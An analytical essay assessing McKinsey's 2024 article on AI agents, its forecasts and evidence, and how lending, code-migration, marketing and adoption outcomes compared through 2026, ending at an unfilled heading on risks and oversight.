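# Michael Chui and his co-authors on AI agents as the next frontier of generative AI (2024)

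## What did the article claim, and on what basis?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Most people first used it as a chatbot, which answers a typed question and leaves the person to take any next steps. *Why agents are the next frontier of generative AI* is a short article about a later stage in which the software would take those steps too. Lareina Yee, Michael Chui and Roger Roberts wrote it with Stephen Xu. The McKinsey Quarterly, the magazine of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, published it online on 24 July 2024, ahead of a themed issue on technology that October.

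Chui is a senior fellow at QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, where he leads research on how new technologies affect business and the economy. According to McKinsey's profile, *Michael Chui*, he has a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science from Indiana University and was the first chief information officer of the city of Bloomington, Indiana.

Chui was studying automation well before ChatGPT. In McKinsey's *Four fundamentals of workplace automation* (November 2015), he and his co-authors broke American jobs down into roughly 2,000 activities and assessed each against 18 capabilities a machine might have, from fine motor skills to producing natural language. They estimated that technology already demonstrated at the time could automate 45 percent of the activities people are paid for, but fewer than 5 percent of whole occupations. Mortgage-loan officers, for instance, would spend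 less time on rote paperwork and more on exceptions. If machines could process language as well as the median person, another 13 percent of activities would become automatable. By 2024 language models had come much closer to that level, and the agents article is largely about what might follow.

### The terms

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that works with text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on one. An AI agent is software built on a foundation model that plans steps, uses tools and acts towards a goal. The authors give the example of a business trip. A chatbot can suggest an itinerary, but an agent would also book the flights and the hotel, dealing with each travel site in turn. In a multiagent system, several agents with different roles share one piece of work.

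A workflow is the sequence of steps, people and tools used to get a piece of work done. Companies have automated workflows for decades, mostly with rule-based software, which follows "if this, then that" instructions written in advance. In *Agentic AI explained*, a later McKinsey video interview, Chui still recommended such software wherever a business needs exactly the same result every time, for compliance reasons for example, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. He described agents in that interview as systems that "can do things in the world".

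### The claim, the forecasts and the caveats

Chui and his co-authors' central claim was that "the technology is moving from thought to action." They wrote that generative AI had until then mostly answered questions and generated content, and they expected it to start executing "complex, multistep workflows" across the digital tools that companies already use. For example, an engineer might describe a new software feature in ordinary English, and a programmer agent would write, test, revise and deploy the code.

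From this the authors drew several forecasts, some of them specific enough to check. They wrote that agents could become as commonplace as chatbots "are today", meaning in July 2024. They did not say by when or how to measure this, so whether the forecast comes true depends heavily on whether one counts people who have ever used an agent, companies that have bought one, or the share of work that passes through agents. It also depends on what counts as an agent, since a looser definition makes the forecast easier to fulfil. Xu later complained, in the same video interview, that people were using the word "agentic" to mean a lot of different things.

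Chui and his co-authors thought increasing investment could result in agentic systems for business use "being deployed at scale over the next few years". If a few years means three or four, the period ends in 2027 or 2028, and more than half of it has passed as of December 2026.

They also expected agents to act as "skilled virtual coworkers", working as members of the team rather than as tools like earlier software. The article gives the timing as "eventually" in the main text but "soon" in a line accompanying one of the exhibits. This is also the hardest of their forecasts to score, though they did suggest a rough standard. Agents, like new staff, would need considerable testing, training and coaching before anyone could trust them to work independently. An agent that still needs someone to check all its work has not met that standard, even if it is useful.

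It seems fair to treat these forecasts as claims that the outcomes were reasonably likely, even though they all contain the word "could" and a strict reader might object that such a claim never turns out false. The authors used the forecasts as a reason for executives to start preparing, which makes little sense unless they thought the outcomes reasonably likely.

The article's caveats are prominent. Chui and his co-authors called the technology "nascent" early on and "quite nascent" later, and they wrote that it needed further technical development before it would be ready for businesses to deploy. They presented their three worked examples (loan underwriting, modernising old software, and online marketing campaigns) as hypothetical. Their immediate advice stopped short of handing work over to agents. They suggested that organisations learn about agents, consider which core processes might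 benefit, try out the available toolkits, and begin writing down how they actually do their work.

When McKinsey (2024) promoted the article in an email newsletter that month, it wrote that generative AI was "about to take a major leap forward" and described virtual coworkers able to complete complex workflows. It left out the article's warning that the technology was not yet ready for business.

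### The evidence

The article's evidence is mostly a list of products, with no experiment, new dataset or account of a named company that had put an agent to work. The authors pointed to Microsoft Copilot, Amazon Q and Google's then-unreleased Project Astra as assistants that were shifting from supplying knowledge to taking action. They named Adept, crewAI and Imbue as organisations developing agents, and AutoGen and LangChain among the toolkits developers could use to build their own. This is decent evidence that suppliers were putting money into agents. It does not show how often those agents finished a job correctly or what a finished job cost, and deployment at scale depends on both.

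The article's only survey figure covers AI of any kind, not agents specifically. Chui and his co-authors wrote that "more than 72 percent" of the companies in McKinsey's latest survey were deploying AI, and inferred that it would not be surprising to see companies begin to include agents in their plans. The figure comes from McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024), an online survey of 1,363 people that ran from 22 February to 5 March. Of these, 981 said their organisations had adopted AI in at least one business function, which could include the analytical models that firms had used for years before ChatGPT. The share for generative AI in regular use was 65 percent, and McKinsey reported no figure for agents.

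Other results from the same survey are more relevant to the forecast and less encouraging. About half of the reported uses of generative AI relied on off-the-shelf tools with little or no customisation, which are far from systems that work inside a company's own data and software. Only 46 of 876 respondents, about one in twenty, attributed more than a tenth of their organisation's operating earnings to generative AI. 44 percent said their organisations had already suffered at least one negative consequence from using it, most often inaccuracy. These results don't refute a forecast about the next few years, but they do show that most companies in early 2024 were at an earlier stage than the 72 percent figure suggests.

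In the passage on loan underwriting, Chui and his co-authors wrote that agents can produce work good enough to shorten rounds of review by 20 to 60 percent. They named no client, study or other source for the range, and they gave no baseline. They had just called this use of agents hypothetical, although the present tense makes the figure sound like a measurement. The range may come from McKinsey's consulting work or it may be an estimate, but in either case it deserves very little weight.

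The case rests mainly on reasoning about what foundation models, by design, should be able to do that hand-written rules could not. That is a respectable way to argue about a technology that barely exists yet, but it offers little basis for predicting timing.

McKinsey also sells advice on adopting this technology and builds some of it for clients. The firm's profile of the lead author, *Lareina Yee*, says she helps software and AI companies bring new technologies to market and heads an alliance programme with more than 100 technology collaborators. The firm's profile of her co-author, *Stephen Xu*, says his teams have supported more than 150 generative AI product builds and mentions a rollout of sales agents on Agentforce, a Salesforce product. Some of that work came after the article, as did two larger ventures. McKinsey and Google Cloud, whose parent company supplied one of the article's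 examples, formed a joint group to develop AI systems and agents for clients. In May 2026, McKinsey (2026) announced a collaboration aimed at regulated industries with AppliedAI, whose platform uses agents to run business processes.

So the firm stood to gain if executives believed the forecasts, though this doesn't make them wrong. The caveats conflict with that interest less than one might think, since a technology that looks promising but is hard to install is a good one to sell advice about.

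### Earlier and later versions of the argument

Much of the argument had appeared two months earlier in McKinsey's *The promise and the reality of gen AI agents in the enterprise* (2024), in which the firm's publishing director, Barr Seitz, interviewed three of its partners, Jorge Amar, Lari Hämäläinen and Nicolai von Bismarck. Chui did not take part in the interview. Hämäläinen defined agents as software that can orchestrate complex workflows and coordinate several agents, and he said they were getting much closer to being "true virtual workers". Amar made the economic case that the July article repeats, which is that companies have a "long tail" of varied tasks, each too costly to automate separately, and agents might make them worth automating.

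The interview offered more evidence, mostly from customer service. Leaders at the computer maker Lenovo reported that their software engineers were getting improvements of 10 percent, rising to 15, and that call handling time had improved by a double-digit percentage. Both figures are self-reported. Lenovo's systems were also agents in a weaker sense than the July article's, since they mostly helped a human who stayed in charge. Linda Yao, one of the Lenovo executives, called them "a good assistant" and hoped that they would later become deputies. This weaker sense probably explains how McKinsey could describe agents at work in May and write in July that the technology was not ready for business. Amar also acknowledged limits, saying that the promising results came from "controlled environments with a small group of customers or agents."

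Hämäläinen also gave a calculation that the July article left out, although it is central to the article's claim. Suppose a language model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 percent of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting the whole task right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. On the same assumptions, a model would need to get about 99 percent of steps right to complete nine in ten such tasks correctly. An error rate of one in five is annoying in a chatbot but makes an agent close to useless for long tasks. Hämäläinen used the calculation to describe early LLMs. He said that better models, automatic checking of answers and an experienced person for the tricky cases had since improved results, but he gave no newer figure.

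The financial estimate behind the argument came from a still earlier publication, McKinsey's June 2023 report on the economic potential of generative AI, whose authors included Yee, Chui and Roberts. As Amar summarised it in the interview, generative AI could yield between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion of value a year across more than 60 business uses. That estimate covers the potential of the whole technology, including chatbots, and Amar added that how much of it companies would realise depended on how quickly they transformed the way they work. In the July article, Chui and his co-authors did not repeat the estimate or put a separate value on agents. They added to the earlier publications a general account, no longer centred on customer service, of how a team of agents might divide up a job, along with the three worked examples.

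McKinsey reused parts of the article in *What is an AI agent?* (March 2025), an explainer that repeats the phrase about thought and action, the reasons for expecting agents to succeed, and the step-by-step account of how they work. The wording is bolder in places. Chui and his co-authors had written that agents "have the potential to handle" unusual situations, but McKinsey now wrote that they can. It also suggested that agents might become as common as mobile applications, where the article had compared them with chatbots. The explainer omits the statement that the technology was not ready for business deployment. McKinsey still described the evolution of agents as "only just beginning", but also wrote that much of the work was "moving out of the lab to full scale".

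In the May 2024 interview, Amar cited 5,000 customer service agents, all of them people, who resolved 14 percent more issues an hour with help from generative AI. The explainer attributes the 14 percent increase to organisations with "gen AI–enabled customer service agents", directly after a sentence about customer service bots, so a reader could easily think autonomous software had achieved what people did with an assistant.

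McKinsey also reused the examples of loan underwriting, code modernisation and marketing campaigns in its explainer, eight months after the article. It still called them hypothetical, and offered them as a glimpse of what might be possible "in the future", rather than "the not-too-distant future" as it had written in July 2024.

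## Why did the authors expect agents to do what earlier automation could not?

Automating a task with rules has a fixed cost. Someone has to work out how people do the task, anticipate how it can vary, write rules for those variations and test them. The company recovers that cost only if the task comes up often enough. Suppose a rule costs $5,000 to write and test and saves $10 each time it applies. It pays for itself after 500 uses. A payroll rule would easily be used that often, but a rule for a business trip with two airlines, a hotel loyalty scheme and a dinner reservation probably wouldn't, and companies have many tasks like that trip.

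Rare tasks make up the "long tail" that Amar had described in May 2024, and McKinsey's July article centred its case for agents on them. A foundation model is already trained on broad data, so in principle a company can use one system for thousands of these tasks without building separate software for each. The company still pays for every run and for someone to check the result. A rare task has no long record of past successes to rely on, so checking may use up much of the saving. The argument is strongest where a person can check the work much faster than they could have done it.

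### Three reasons, and what they depend on

Chui and his co-authors gave three reasons for thinking that foundation models could handle these tasks. One is that rule-based software breaks down in situations its designers did not foresee, whereas an agent might adapt. This depends on the model handling unfamiliar cases well, and on somebody noticing when it doesn't. Rule-based software often stops when it meets an unexpected case, but a language model nearly always produces an answer, which can look polished even when it is wrong.

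The same four authors later gave an example of this in *One year of agentic AI* (Yee, Chui and colleagues, 2025). A legal-services company's document-review system suddenly became less accurate on a new set of cases, and the cause turned out to be poor-quality data from certain users. The team improved its data collection, gave formatting guidelines to the people supplying documents, and adjusted how the system parsed the documents. So part of the fix was to make the inputs less varied, which is roughly what one does for a rule-based system.

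Another reason is that agents take instructions in ordinary language, so an experienced underwriter could direct one without a programmer. But those instructions depend on knowledge that experienced staff have often never written down, so the article advises starting to document it. Yee and colleagues later added that experts must write out or label the outputs they want for given inputs, sometimes thousands of them for a complex agent.

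Ordinary language also makes it easy to leave things out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, give a hypothetical example similar to the article's business trip. A chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request for a hotel and flights to Sydney, but omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. They propose a structured form in which an empty field makes the booking agent stop and request the missing information. This brings back some of the formal specification that natural language was supposed to make unnecessary.

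The last reason is that agents can use the software a company already has. Without foundation models, engineers have to build each connection between systems, or staff have to copy results from one program to another. A model can learn to operate the programs itself, but only if it has access to them and the data inside are in reasonable order. Chui and his co-authors therefore told companies to prepare by organising their data and IT systems.

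### From an instruction to a loan memo

Chui and his co-authors described an agent system's work in four steps. First, a user gives an instruction, and the system asks for clarification if needed. The system then turns the instruction into a plan, and a manager agent divides the plan into tasks and assigns them to specialist agents, which draw on the organisation's data and software. Next, the system improves its output, asking the user for more information or comments. Finally, it takes the action needed to complete the request, such as making a booking.

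The accompanying diagram differs slightly. According to the text description in McKinsey's *Meet your virtual coworker*, it shows a manager agent directing an analyst, a checker and a planner, and its fourth step is to revise the draft after the user's feedback. The diagram therefore ends with a better document and lacks the step that would justify the phrase about moving from thought to action.

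The loan example also ends with a document, a credit-risk memo that sets out how risky it would be to lend to a borrower. At present, a relationship manager works with the borrower and credit analysts to prepare the analysis, and a credit manager reviews it. In the hypothetical agent version, a person first supplies a high-level work plan with the relevant rules, standards and conditions. A relationship-manager agent handles communication between the borrower and the bank. An executor agent compiles the documents and forwards them to a financial-analyst agent, which examines debt using the cash-flow statements and calculates financial ratios. A critic agent looks for discrepancies and errors and sends back comments, and the cycle repeats until the memo is complete. Human credit analysts can then open any passage or figure to see the tasks and data behind it.

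This is a sensible division of labour, but the critic can only catch errors in what it checks. Suppose the executor collects last year's cash-flow statement by mistake. The analyst agent may calculate every ratio from it correctly, and a critic that only rechecks the calculations will approve a memo about the wrong year. To catch the mistake, the critic would have to check the source documents or have a list of the ones required.

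Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams of this kind against single agents on six sets of tasks, giving each the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, the closest of the six to the loan example, teams with a manager averaged 0.631 and single agents 0.349, since several agents could look into different sources at once. On a planning game set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, teams with a manager scored 0.282 and single agents 0.568, because the manager split three-step jobs into pointless subtasks. Having a managed team made almost no difference on common office tasks, which is a problem for an article about agents working across a company's many applications.

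Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. The case for using a team of specialist agents may therefore have weakened, although agents in general have become more promising. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare outside coding.

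### How errors add up

Hämäläinen's calculation about long tasks also applies to the loan design. On his assumption of independent, uncorrected errors, if a memo needs 20 steps and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. A critic that cut the error rate per step from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise that chance to 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 percent. These numbers are made up, but they show why the design relies so heavily on the critic.

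To cut the error rate per step from 5 percent to 1 percent, the critic has to find four out of five errors and get them corrected, without spoiling work that was already right. If it also ruins one correct step in a hundred, the error rate per step is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 2 percent, and the chance of a flawless memo falls to about 67 percent.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured both effects. A planner agent proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on it, and a critic reviewed the result. Depending on the model, the critic corrected a wrong answer on 2.7 to 5.2 percent of questions and spoiled a right one on 0.25 to 1.9 percent. (The paper does not say what these are percentages of, but all questions best fits its accuracy figures.) The least helpful critic, Claude Sonnet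 4, spoiled nearly two answers for every three it corrected. By a rough calculation from these results, the critics removed about a fifth of the errors that reached them, after subtracting the errors they introduced. The critics were given only the question and the earlier answers, and models from late 2026 would probably do better, but removing four in five errors is still a demanding target.

The assumption that errors are independent can fail in two places, with opposite effects. If errors cluster, so that a few difficult borrowers cause most of the mistakes, more than 36 percent of memos will be flawless. If every memo were either entirely right or entirely wrong, 95 percent would be flawless. Some clustering seems to happen. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that, on three tests of agents, between 20 and 48 percent of failures resembled cases where an agent's earlier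 mistakes led to further ones.

Errors that the critic shares with the agent it checks are much worse, because the critic misses them. If it catches only two errors in five, the error rate per step is 3 percent and the chance of a flawless memo is about 54 percent.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this danger "monoculture collapse". Agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, and companies usually use one model throughout because it is cheaper and easier to maintain. The authors imagine five fraud-detection agents, adapted from a single base model, that all miss the same new scheme. Because the five agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. The authors still see a use for critics, and warn that agents are more likely to reinforce each other's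 mistakes when none of them has the job of criticising or verifying.

Giving the critic a different model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

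Adding more critics has the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Even at that level, the ten provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same answer: n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation.

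### Can one AI system check another?

Chui defended this kind of checking in *Agentic AI explained*, the McKinsey video interview, saying that companies could use AI as its own guardrail because it is "often easier for both people and AI to identify something incorrect" than to produce something correct. His colleague Dave Kerr was more doubtful, replying that when one agent checks another, a system you don't fully trust is assessing another you don't fully trust. He thought AI checks were an essential first line of defence, but that companies would still need people to evaluate the work at some point.

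Some evidence supports Chui's view. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. They were consistently better at judging steps than at getting them right. A checker that approved everything would have scored the same on both, so the models were detecting real errors.

But finding an error is easier than fixing it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, cites a finding that models correcting their own reasoning without an outside check do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison from the survey, a model that was right 66 percent of the time corrected about 27 percent of its own errors, while a model right 94 percent of the time corrected only about 17 percent. Presumably the few errors a strong model makes are the hardest for it to detect.

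Kerr seems to be right when a critic has only its own judgement to rely on. Chui's point is strongest when the critic can use something outside the model, for example by recalculating a debt ratio in a spreadsheet or comparing a figure with the bank statement it came from. A second language model helps much less in judging whether to believe a borrower's explanation for a bad year.

### How the authors narrowed the argument

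*One year of agentic AI*, published in September 2025, draws on more than 50 agent projects that McKinsey had led and dozens of others. The tone is more sober than in 2024. The four authors wrote that many companies were struggling to see value from their investments and that some were rehiring people where agents had failed. They did not say how many of the projects succeeded, so their lessons are best read as the judgement of experienced consultants.

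Yee and colleagues kept the long-tail argument but defined its limits more clearly. They wrote that agents suit work that varies widely and has little standardisation, such as extracting complex financial information. In tightly governed work that follows predictable logic, such as investor onboarding or regulatory disclosures, agents could add more uncertainty than value. They recommended rules for repetitive tasks with structured input, predictive analytics or ordinary generative AI for many other tasks, and agents only for multistep decisions with "a long tail of highly variable inputs and contexts".

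Chui's preference for rules when a result must be identical every time fits this boundary. In the McKinsey interview, Kerr said that banks have long done credit scoring with spreadsheets and rules, and that using a language model for it would be like "using a nuclear missile to swat a fly." So even in the loan example, it would probably be sensible to leave the score and the ratios to conventional software and use agents to collect the documents and draft the analysis.

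The authors mainly learned that redesigning the workflow matters more than the agent. Companies had built great-looking agents that did not improve the overall process. Yee and colleagues advised them to map the process, identify where it causes people trouble, and choose a tool for each step. An insurer handling claims might combine rules, predictive models, generative AI and agents, with the agents coordinating the rest. Much of what the agents coordinate in this example is older software, whereas in the 2024 design a manager agent directed other agents.

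Several of the other lessons concern the work needed to make agents dependable. The authors told companies to test agents continually against experts' judgements and to check every step of a workflow, since a company that tracks only outcomes will struggle to find out what went wrong. They also recommended building agents that several workflows can share. In their experience this eliminates 30 to 50 percent of "nonessential work", though they did not explain how they measured that.

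How easily work can be checked may be a better test of where agents belong than high variance. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that agents do well in software engineering, where programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle most in fields such as law, where verification takes a qualified practitioner. Both fields are full of unusual cases. A credit memo falls between them, since software can check the figures but not the assessment of the borrower.

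## Have the projected uses and the wider adoption come about?

### Lending

Some banks now use teams of agents to draft credit analyses, much as McKinsey imagined in its 2024 article. How much time this saves is less clear. In that article, McKinsey estimated that agents would shorten review cycles by 20 to 60 percent, but gave no source. In *The future is agentic*, a later article on corporate credit, it put the "productivity uplift" at 40 to 80 percent per use, citing its own experience with clients.

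The later range measures gains in productivity and the earlier one measured time saved, so the later one is not necessarily an improvement. If productivity rises by 40 percent, an analyst finishes 1.4 memos in the time one used to take, so each memo takes 1/1.4, or 71 percent, of the old time, a saving of 29 percent. An 80 percent rise saves 44 percent. On this reading, the new range fits inside the old one. However, McKinsey may have meant time saved. Its one worked case is an unnamed financial institution that halved the time it spends on financial-risk analyses, which is a productivity rise of 100 percent, above the top of the range. The 80 percent also looks more like a goal than a typical result, since McKinsey wrote that a first version can deliver 40 percent and the "target state" up to 80.

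The unnamed institution's system is close to the 2024 design. Agents draft the analysis and flag missing information and departures from policy, and a credit officer edits the draft before approving it. Financial risk is one part of a credit review, which also covers the borrower's business model and industry. If financial risk took up 40 percent of the work, halving that part would shorten the whole review by 20 percent, the bottom of the original range. McKinsey gave no error rates and did not say whether the saving accounts for the time officers spend checking the drafts.

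McKinsey named only one bank, Deutsche Bank. Its chief risk officer, Marcus Chromik, told McKinsey that clients no longer wait weeks for a decision. He gave no figures and said it was "early days".

Few banks had got this far when the 2024 article came out. In the second half of that year, McKinsey and the International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers surveyed 44 financial institutions about generative AI in commercial credit. According to McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, none had fully deployed it to synthesise information for credit decisions, the use closest to the loan example. About 12 institutions (27 percent) were running pilots. More than two in five had slowed development after disappointing outcomes, partly because the systems were not accurate enough. Many also struggled to validate the models, in part because they had no historical data on their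 performance.

Later accounts from inside McKinsey differ. In the McKinsey interview *Banking and AI*, one speaker describes credit and customer-onboarding processes that are "largely automated through agentic AI", while another, Saptarshi Ganguly, says very few pilots have scaled. Both could be right if a few banks are far ahead of the rest.

Getting such a system to work takes a lot of correction. In *One year of agentic AI*, Yee and colleagues described a global bank that used agents for credit-risk analysis and know-your-customer checks, which establish who a client is. Whenever the agents and a human disagreed about whether a case met the intake guidelines, the team looked for the gap in the logic, refined the criteria and reran the tests. The agents' first analyses were too general, so the team added more agents and asked the agents "why" several times in a row. Yee and colleagues reported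 that the agents then performed well, but did not say how often they had disagreed with people before or after the changes. Agreement with credit officers is also only an indirect measure of whether the borrower will repay, and defaults can take years to appear.

In *The future is agentic*, McKinsey suggested letting agents make instant decisions on simple, low-risk credit while keeping the most complex and risky cases mostly manual. This is sensible, but it nearly reverses the 2024 article's long-tail argument, because simple loans are the ones ordinary software already handles well.

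### Old software

In their 2024 McKinsey article, Chui and his co-authors proposed migrating old software with one agent to document and translate the code and another to criticise the documentation and write tests. They said a company could then reuse the components in other migrations, making each one cheaper, but they gave no figure for the saving.

In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a large, related project. Some Google systems identified items with 32-bit numbers, which run out at 2,147,483,647. Switching to 64-bit numbers solves this, but any code that uses the identifier may then need changing. Google's developers had once done this by hand for a single identifier, which took about two years.

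In the new system, conventional software searched the code every night for references to an identifier, including indirect references up to five links away, and ruled out those that clearly needed no change. A language model edited the files containing the rest. The system discarded any edit that left the file malformed, that the model classified as unnecessary when prompted, or that failed to compile or pass the existing tests. A developer then reviewed the remaining edits, and the team that owned the code gave final approval.

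Over twelve months, three developers completed 39 of these migrations, with 595 code changes. The model generated 74 percent of the changes, but people then edited just over half of those, so the model alone produced only 36 percent of all changes. The model made 69 percent of the edits when measured by characters.

The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration took. They had not tracked their hours, they had helped to shape the system through their feedback, and there was no comparison group. Their estimate may also miss much of the reviewing, which was done by 306 people in 149 teams. The two largest migrations, which made up half of all the edits, needed a slow and careful release that the system did not speed up.

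This is decent evidence that a language model can take over much of a tedious migration, and Google's use of one system for 39 migrations supports the article's point about reuse. It is weaker evidence for agents, because software with fixed rules, rather than the model, planned the work and decided how to check it. Lengthening a number is also much easier than translating a forty-year-old banking system into a new language. In *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of migrations and report that language models can cut the time significantly. They call their article an experience report and do not compare the results with other methods.

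Both accounts date from early 2025, and models have become far more capable since. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

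The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every set of assumptions tested. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

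A bigger doubt is how well the tests resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, which is closer to what a business would want, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Because these were extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and the internal work was research, the gap for code migration could be quite different.

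I expect it to be smaller where a company has thorough tests, as Google did, because the tests can immediately show that a change has broken something. Many old systems have few tests, which is why the article proposed having an agent write them. If agents base those tests on their reading of the old code, the tests will repeat any misunderstanding in that reading. Running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results would be safer.

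### Marketing

In the article's marketing example, a marketer describes the target customers, some initial ideas and the channels to use. Agents for strategy, content, copywriting and design then develop and test a campaign, and a person checks that it suits the brand.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, last revised October 2026), Ju and Aral tested part of this in an experiment. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 Americans, recruited online, to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report, with prizes for both quantity and quality. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, write copy and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an ad.

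The participants made 11,024 ads, and participants with an AI partner submitted 50 percent more per person. Independent raters scored the AI teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower.

The 50 percent figure is per person. Two people together still made roughly four ads for every three made by one person with an agent, but with twice the labour. Human pairs also had to agree on each submission, which probably slowed them down. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to one person's output. Ju and Aral point to earlier studies in which AI tools made individuals more productive, so the agent probably added something.

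They then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well on click rate, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Judging by the standard error, the AI teams' click rate was probably between 6 percent below and 4 percent above that of the human teams, so neither kind of team is likely to have had a large advantage.

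Ju and Aral estimate that the better text raised the click rate by about 1 percent. Only around 0.14 percent of impressions led to a click, so the gain was about 14 extra clicks per million impressions.

The AI teams' ads were also more alike. This matters because the article proposes that agents try out different campaign ideas, and a marketer learns less from testing ten versions of one idea than ten different ideas.

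GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might well do better, particularly on images. But the participants were members of the public, not professional marketers, and they worked with one assistant on one kind of task. Ju and Aral did not test the more ambitious part of the example, in which a team of agents sets the strategy and runs a campaign across a company's software.

METR's results give some reason for caution about that part. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Choosing a campaign strategy is a similar problem, since it takes judgement and nobody can check the answer quickly. Still, a company eventually sees its sales figures, so it has more to learn from than METR's staff had.

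### Adoption and earnings

Large companies have taken up agents quickly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the August edition of McKinsey's annual survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) reported that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Scaling means going beyond experiments and pilots. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

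This is reasonable progress towards the 2024 forecast of deployment at scale within a few years, though the bar is fairly low, since an organisation counts if it is scaling agents in just one business function. Respondents most often reported scaling them in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Nearly a third said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with agentic coding tools. The software example is therefore probably the furthest along of the article's three.

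The financial results are much weaker. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating earnings to AI, about the same as the year before. About 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of earnings to it and called its impact significant. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so the share for agents alone can be no larger.

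All of this evidence comes from individuals describing themselves and their employers. Each respondent decides what counts as an agent and may not know what other departments are doing. People at companies that care about AI are probably more likely to answer. If these biases stayed the same from year to year, the rise from 27 to 40 percent would be more trustworthy than either number. But "agent" has become a fashionable word, and some companies may be applying it to software they already had.

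The productivity question has a different weakness, which is that people can answer yes whether they save ten minutes a week or a whole day. Few people time their own work, and even Google's developers were estimating. The earnings question is even harder to answer because it requires guessing what the company would have earned without AI.

Even so, the gap between 80 and 37 percent is too large for survey error alone to explain, and the lending and marketing examples suggest how it could arise. If an analyst drafts a memo in half the time but the memo still waits for the weekly credit committee, the borrower gets an answer no sooner. A marketer who makes 50 percent more ads on the same advertising budget may not sell any more. Saving time raises earnings only if the company sells more or spends less, and AI adds its own costs, which about a fifth of respondents said had constrained their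 use of it.

Tinkoff and colleagues emphasise that the most successful 6 percent of companies redesign their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. That fits the examples, but the researchers selected these companies by their results. Redesign may have caused the success, or well-run companies may be better at both redesigning workflows and getting results.

Chui's own explanation, given in the McKinsey interview *Agentic AI explained*, is mostly that "it takes some time to get from hype to real impact", though he said there is usually something concrete behind a wave of hype. He also said that capturing value takes much more than buying a licence. He guessed that within 12 or 24 months people might stop talking about AI because they would expect machines to have it. There is little sign of that in December 2026.

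In *Agents, robots, and us*, a report Chui co-wrote, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours, but they allow for a much longer wait, saying adoption may take decades. They also estimate a potential gain of $2.9 trillion by 2030 if organisations redesign their workflows, though they use "agents" for any machine that automates nonphysical work, a far broader meaning than in the 2024 article.

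A delay is plausible, since companies have had only about two years to reorganise around a technology that keeps changing. But a delay can be used to excuse any disappointing result unless someone says how long it should last. If large companies keep scaling agents for another two or three years and the share reporting any effect on earnings is still around 37 percent, delay will look like a poor explanation.

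## What risks and oversight did the article set out, and has the advice held up?

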